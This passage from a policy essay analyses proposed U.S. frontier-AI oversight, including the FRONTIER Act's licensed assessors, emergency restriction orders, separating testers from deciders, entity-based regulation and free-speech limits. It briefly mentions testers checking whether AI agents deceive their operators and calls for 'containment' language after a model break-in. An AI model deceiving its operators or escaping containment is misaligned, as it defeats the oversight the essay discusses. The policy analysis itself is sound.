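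The most detailed bill in Congress also relies on private assessors. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor could demand unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less opportunity to soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to propose repairs, and the assessor would have seven more to judge whether they were adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report.

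The bill would make assessment compulsory but not a condition of launch, so a developer could launch several models between two of these reports. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also require the assessor, a private firm, to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, as the FDA does for drugs. The bill defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the protection is acceptable, because one values the benefits more highly.

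The firm would face conflicting incentives. Its client chooses it, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But the department would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That gives it a reason to issue long lists of warnings. Victims could sue it only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade careful firms to take on the work, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

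The bill would also override state rules, including the California, New York and Illinois laws named in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, calls it "a bold bet" to replace these laws with a federal one that might not survive review. The post also criticises the bill's sponsors for dropping the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. Employees could report a danger to the Commerce Department, but the bill would not protect their jobs. Assessors could therefore lose useful evidence, because a company's staff often know which tests it avoided.

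The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee session on it in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

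Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a looser plan on 7 October. NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. An aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. The plan does not settle how the government would enforce the standards, so it could create either an assessor or a regulator, depending on whether a model must pass before release.

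### A regulator that tests and decides

A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and rented computing power. In the EU, the Commission already has many of the powers of a regulator over general-purpose models, though routine releases do not need its approval.

A regulator needs people who can interpret a benchmark and people who can defend a decision in court. If it has too few experts, it may approve models based on the developer's own tests, or delay them because nobody is available to evaluate them.

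Londoño expects any vetting agency for AI to suffer from industry influence, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. He considers retaliation a particular danger because AI can produce expressive content, and officials may want to punish companies for output they dislike. Even honest officials may become too cautious, because the public blames them for harm from a model they approved but hardly notices the benefits it loses when they delay a good one.

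Liability can restrain a regulator, but it may also discourage clear standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine to pursue a claim against the government. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data. The law generally bars such claims when it leaves the decision to officials' judgement. A precise rule about which tests a model must undergo would therefore make an AI regulator easier to hold to account, but it would also give the regulator a reason to prefer vague rules.

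### Stopping a model only in an emergency

Congress could also leave ordinary releases to developers and let officials intervene only when a model is exceptionally dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary such a power, in stages.

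| Order | What the secretary needs | Longest duration | Who can review it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days | The department, in a hearing; courts only on certain constitutional claims | No duty to publish, but Congress receives it within three days |
| Final | A written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days | A federal court in Washington | Yes, with redactions |
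| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | 90 days each time | The same court | Yes, with redactions |

Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode before a court could examine the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have had to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. He would also have had to hear from the company first, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. When he lifted the order, he would have had to publish his reasons.

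The U.S. House of Representatives bill has a weakness as a check on such a decision. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has published methods for such assessments. A secretary who published no methods would avoid the duty. Congress could close this gap by requiring a testing body to publish methods by a fixed date.

The bill also makes its procedure the only way federal officials may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid that procedure by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter in June reportedly cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could again present that risk as an export control matter. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the real reason.

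Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress would deal with this better. He accepts that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. But he wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, whatever legal authority the administration uses. These safeguards would cover open-weight models too. Londoño also wants a system set out in statute, with clear criteria limited to significant risks and checks on the officials who apply them. Conner and Londoño come from opposite political traditions, but both object to a power without published limits. Londoño puts more emphasis on leaving development to industry.

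### Should the testers also decide?

One argument for separating evaluation from deployment decisions is that developers speak more openly to people who cannot punish them. AISI's early access to unreleased models supports this, although its loss of access in September 2026 shows the argument's limits. The argument matters less when testers have a legal right of access, since they no longer need to appear harmless to see a model. But it is easier to legally compel developers to hand over models and documents than to make them speak frankly. The EU's AI Office had to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding their voluntary documents insufficient.

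CAISI's experience is evidence against the idea that separation protects testers from political pressure. The centre could not block any release, but the White House still removed its director after four days, and officials held back its reports. A finding can embarrass a government even if no decision depends on it. A fixed term for the director and a legal right to publish would probably protect testers more than a lack of power over releases does.

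A stronger argument for separating testing from the deployment decision is that it exposes value judgements. In the HealthCare.gov case, investigators could later distinguish the testers' findings from the officials' decision to accept the risk. If a single body both tests and decides, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model passed because it improved or because the body became more tolerant of risk.

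There are also good reasons for one body to both test models and decide on their deployment. The person who decides may misunderstand a technical finding, especially when time is short. Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models the day after Amazon's warning. An official with technical training could have asked immediately whether weaker models on the market could do the same thing, which was the central question in the dispute.

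Giving one body both functions also makes responsibility clearer. When they are separate, the testers can say they only measured the model, and the decision-maker can claim to have relied on the test. AISI can also publish an alarming result about a model, only for the developer to release the model the next day without responding. A regulator that allowed a release despite such findings from its own staff would at least have to answer for the decision.

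A separate testing organisation is most valuable when the decision-maker has a stake in the result. Developers want to sell their models, and a government may be a customer of one developer and in a legal dispute with another. When the decision-maker has no such interest, the American committee of 1983 offers a cheaper solution, which is to keep testing and deciding distinct within one agency. The testers would sign findings that their superiors could not edit, and the deciding official would explain in writing how those findings affected the decision.

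The FRONTIER Act would assign assessment and decision-making to different officials, but the official in charge of assessment would not be independent of the one who decides. The act would create an under secretary for AI security to license assessors and receive their reports, while the commerce secretary would issue emergency orders. The secretary would appoint the under secretary and would not need the under secretary's agreement to act.

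### Regulating the company instead of the model

All four roles start from a particular AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation of frontier AI should mainly address the company that develops it. The rules would cover any company that spent more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power. Regulators would then look at the company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects technical secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

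Their main objection to rules about models is that nobody has found a good way to define which models to cover. Many laws set a threshold based on the computing power used in training, but a model can also improve by using more computing power for each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the computation used to generate training data with another model, or the computation used by an AI system that discovered a better design.

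Under this approach, a testing body would work more like a bank supervisor. Its examiners would ask whether a company monitors models during training, reports incidents and follows its own rules. In the Hugging Face break-in, a review before release would have come too late, but an examiner inside the company could have asked why nobody was monitoring the model.

A spending threshold has its own gaps. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on a larger model's answers. A regulator may have no power over foreign developers of open-weight models. Even a well-run company must decide whether a particular model is ready for release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should concern models, as part of a wider regime for the company.

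The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor as saying it concerns only a "handful of companies". A company must meet both conditions, so a start-up that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed assessor, however capable its model was.

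The bill also keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It addresses one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections by counting the computation used in later rounds of training, which now contribute much of a model's ability. But officials could only raise the threshold, not lower it, so they could not extend the law to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

### Licensing and free speech

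In the United States, a law that required permission before release would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections.

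The closest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. But people use models to write and to find information, and a ban on a model restricts those activities too.

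If weights count as speech, the procedure for restricting them would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to either license a film quickly or go to court and justify the ban. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act meets only part of that standard. The secretary has to justify an order, but the first hearing takes place inside the secretary's own department. The developer then has to bring the court case, and the order normally stays in force during the case.

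The reason for a restriction would probably also matter. A rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers is easier to defend than one aimed at its political answers. LawAI argues that the documents in which companies set out their models' values contain protected expression. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says in return for permission to release it. China's official test openly covers political answers. If an American authority published its conditions for release, secret demands would be easier to detect and challenge.

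A laboratory avoids most of these problems, because its findings do not stop anyone from publishing a model. A law requiring developers to publish their own risk assessments could still face a challenge, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech.
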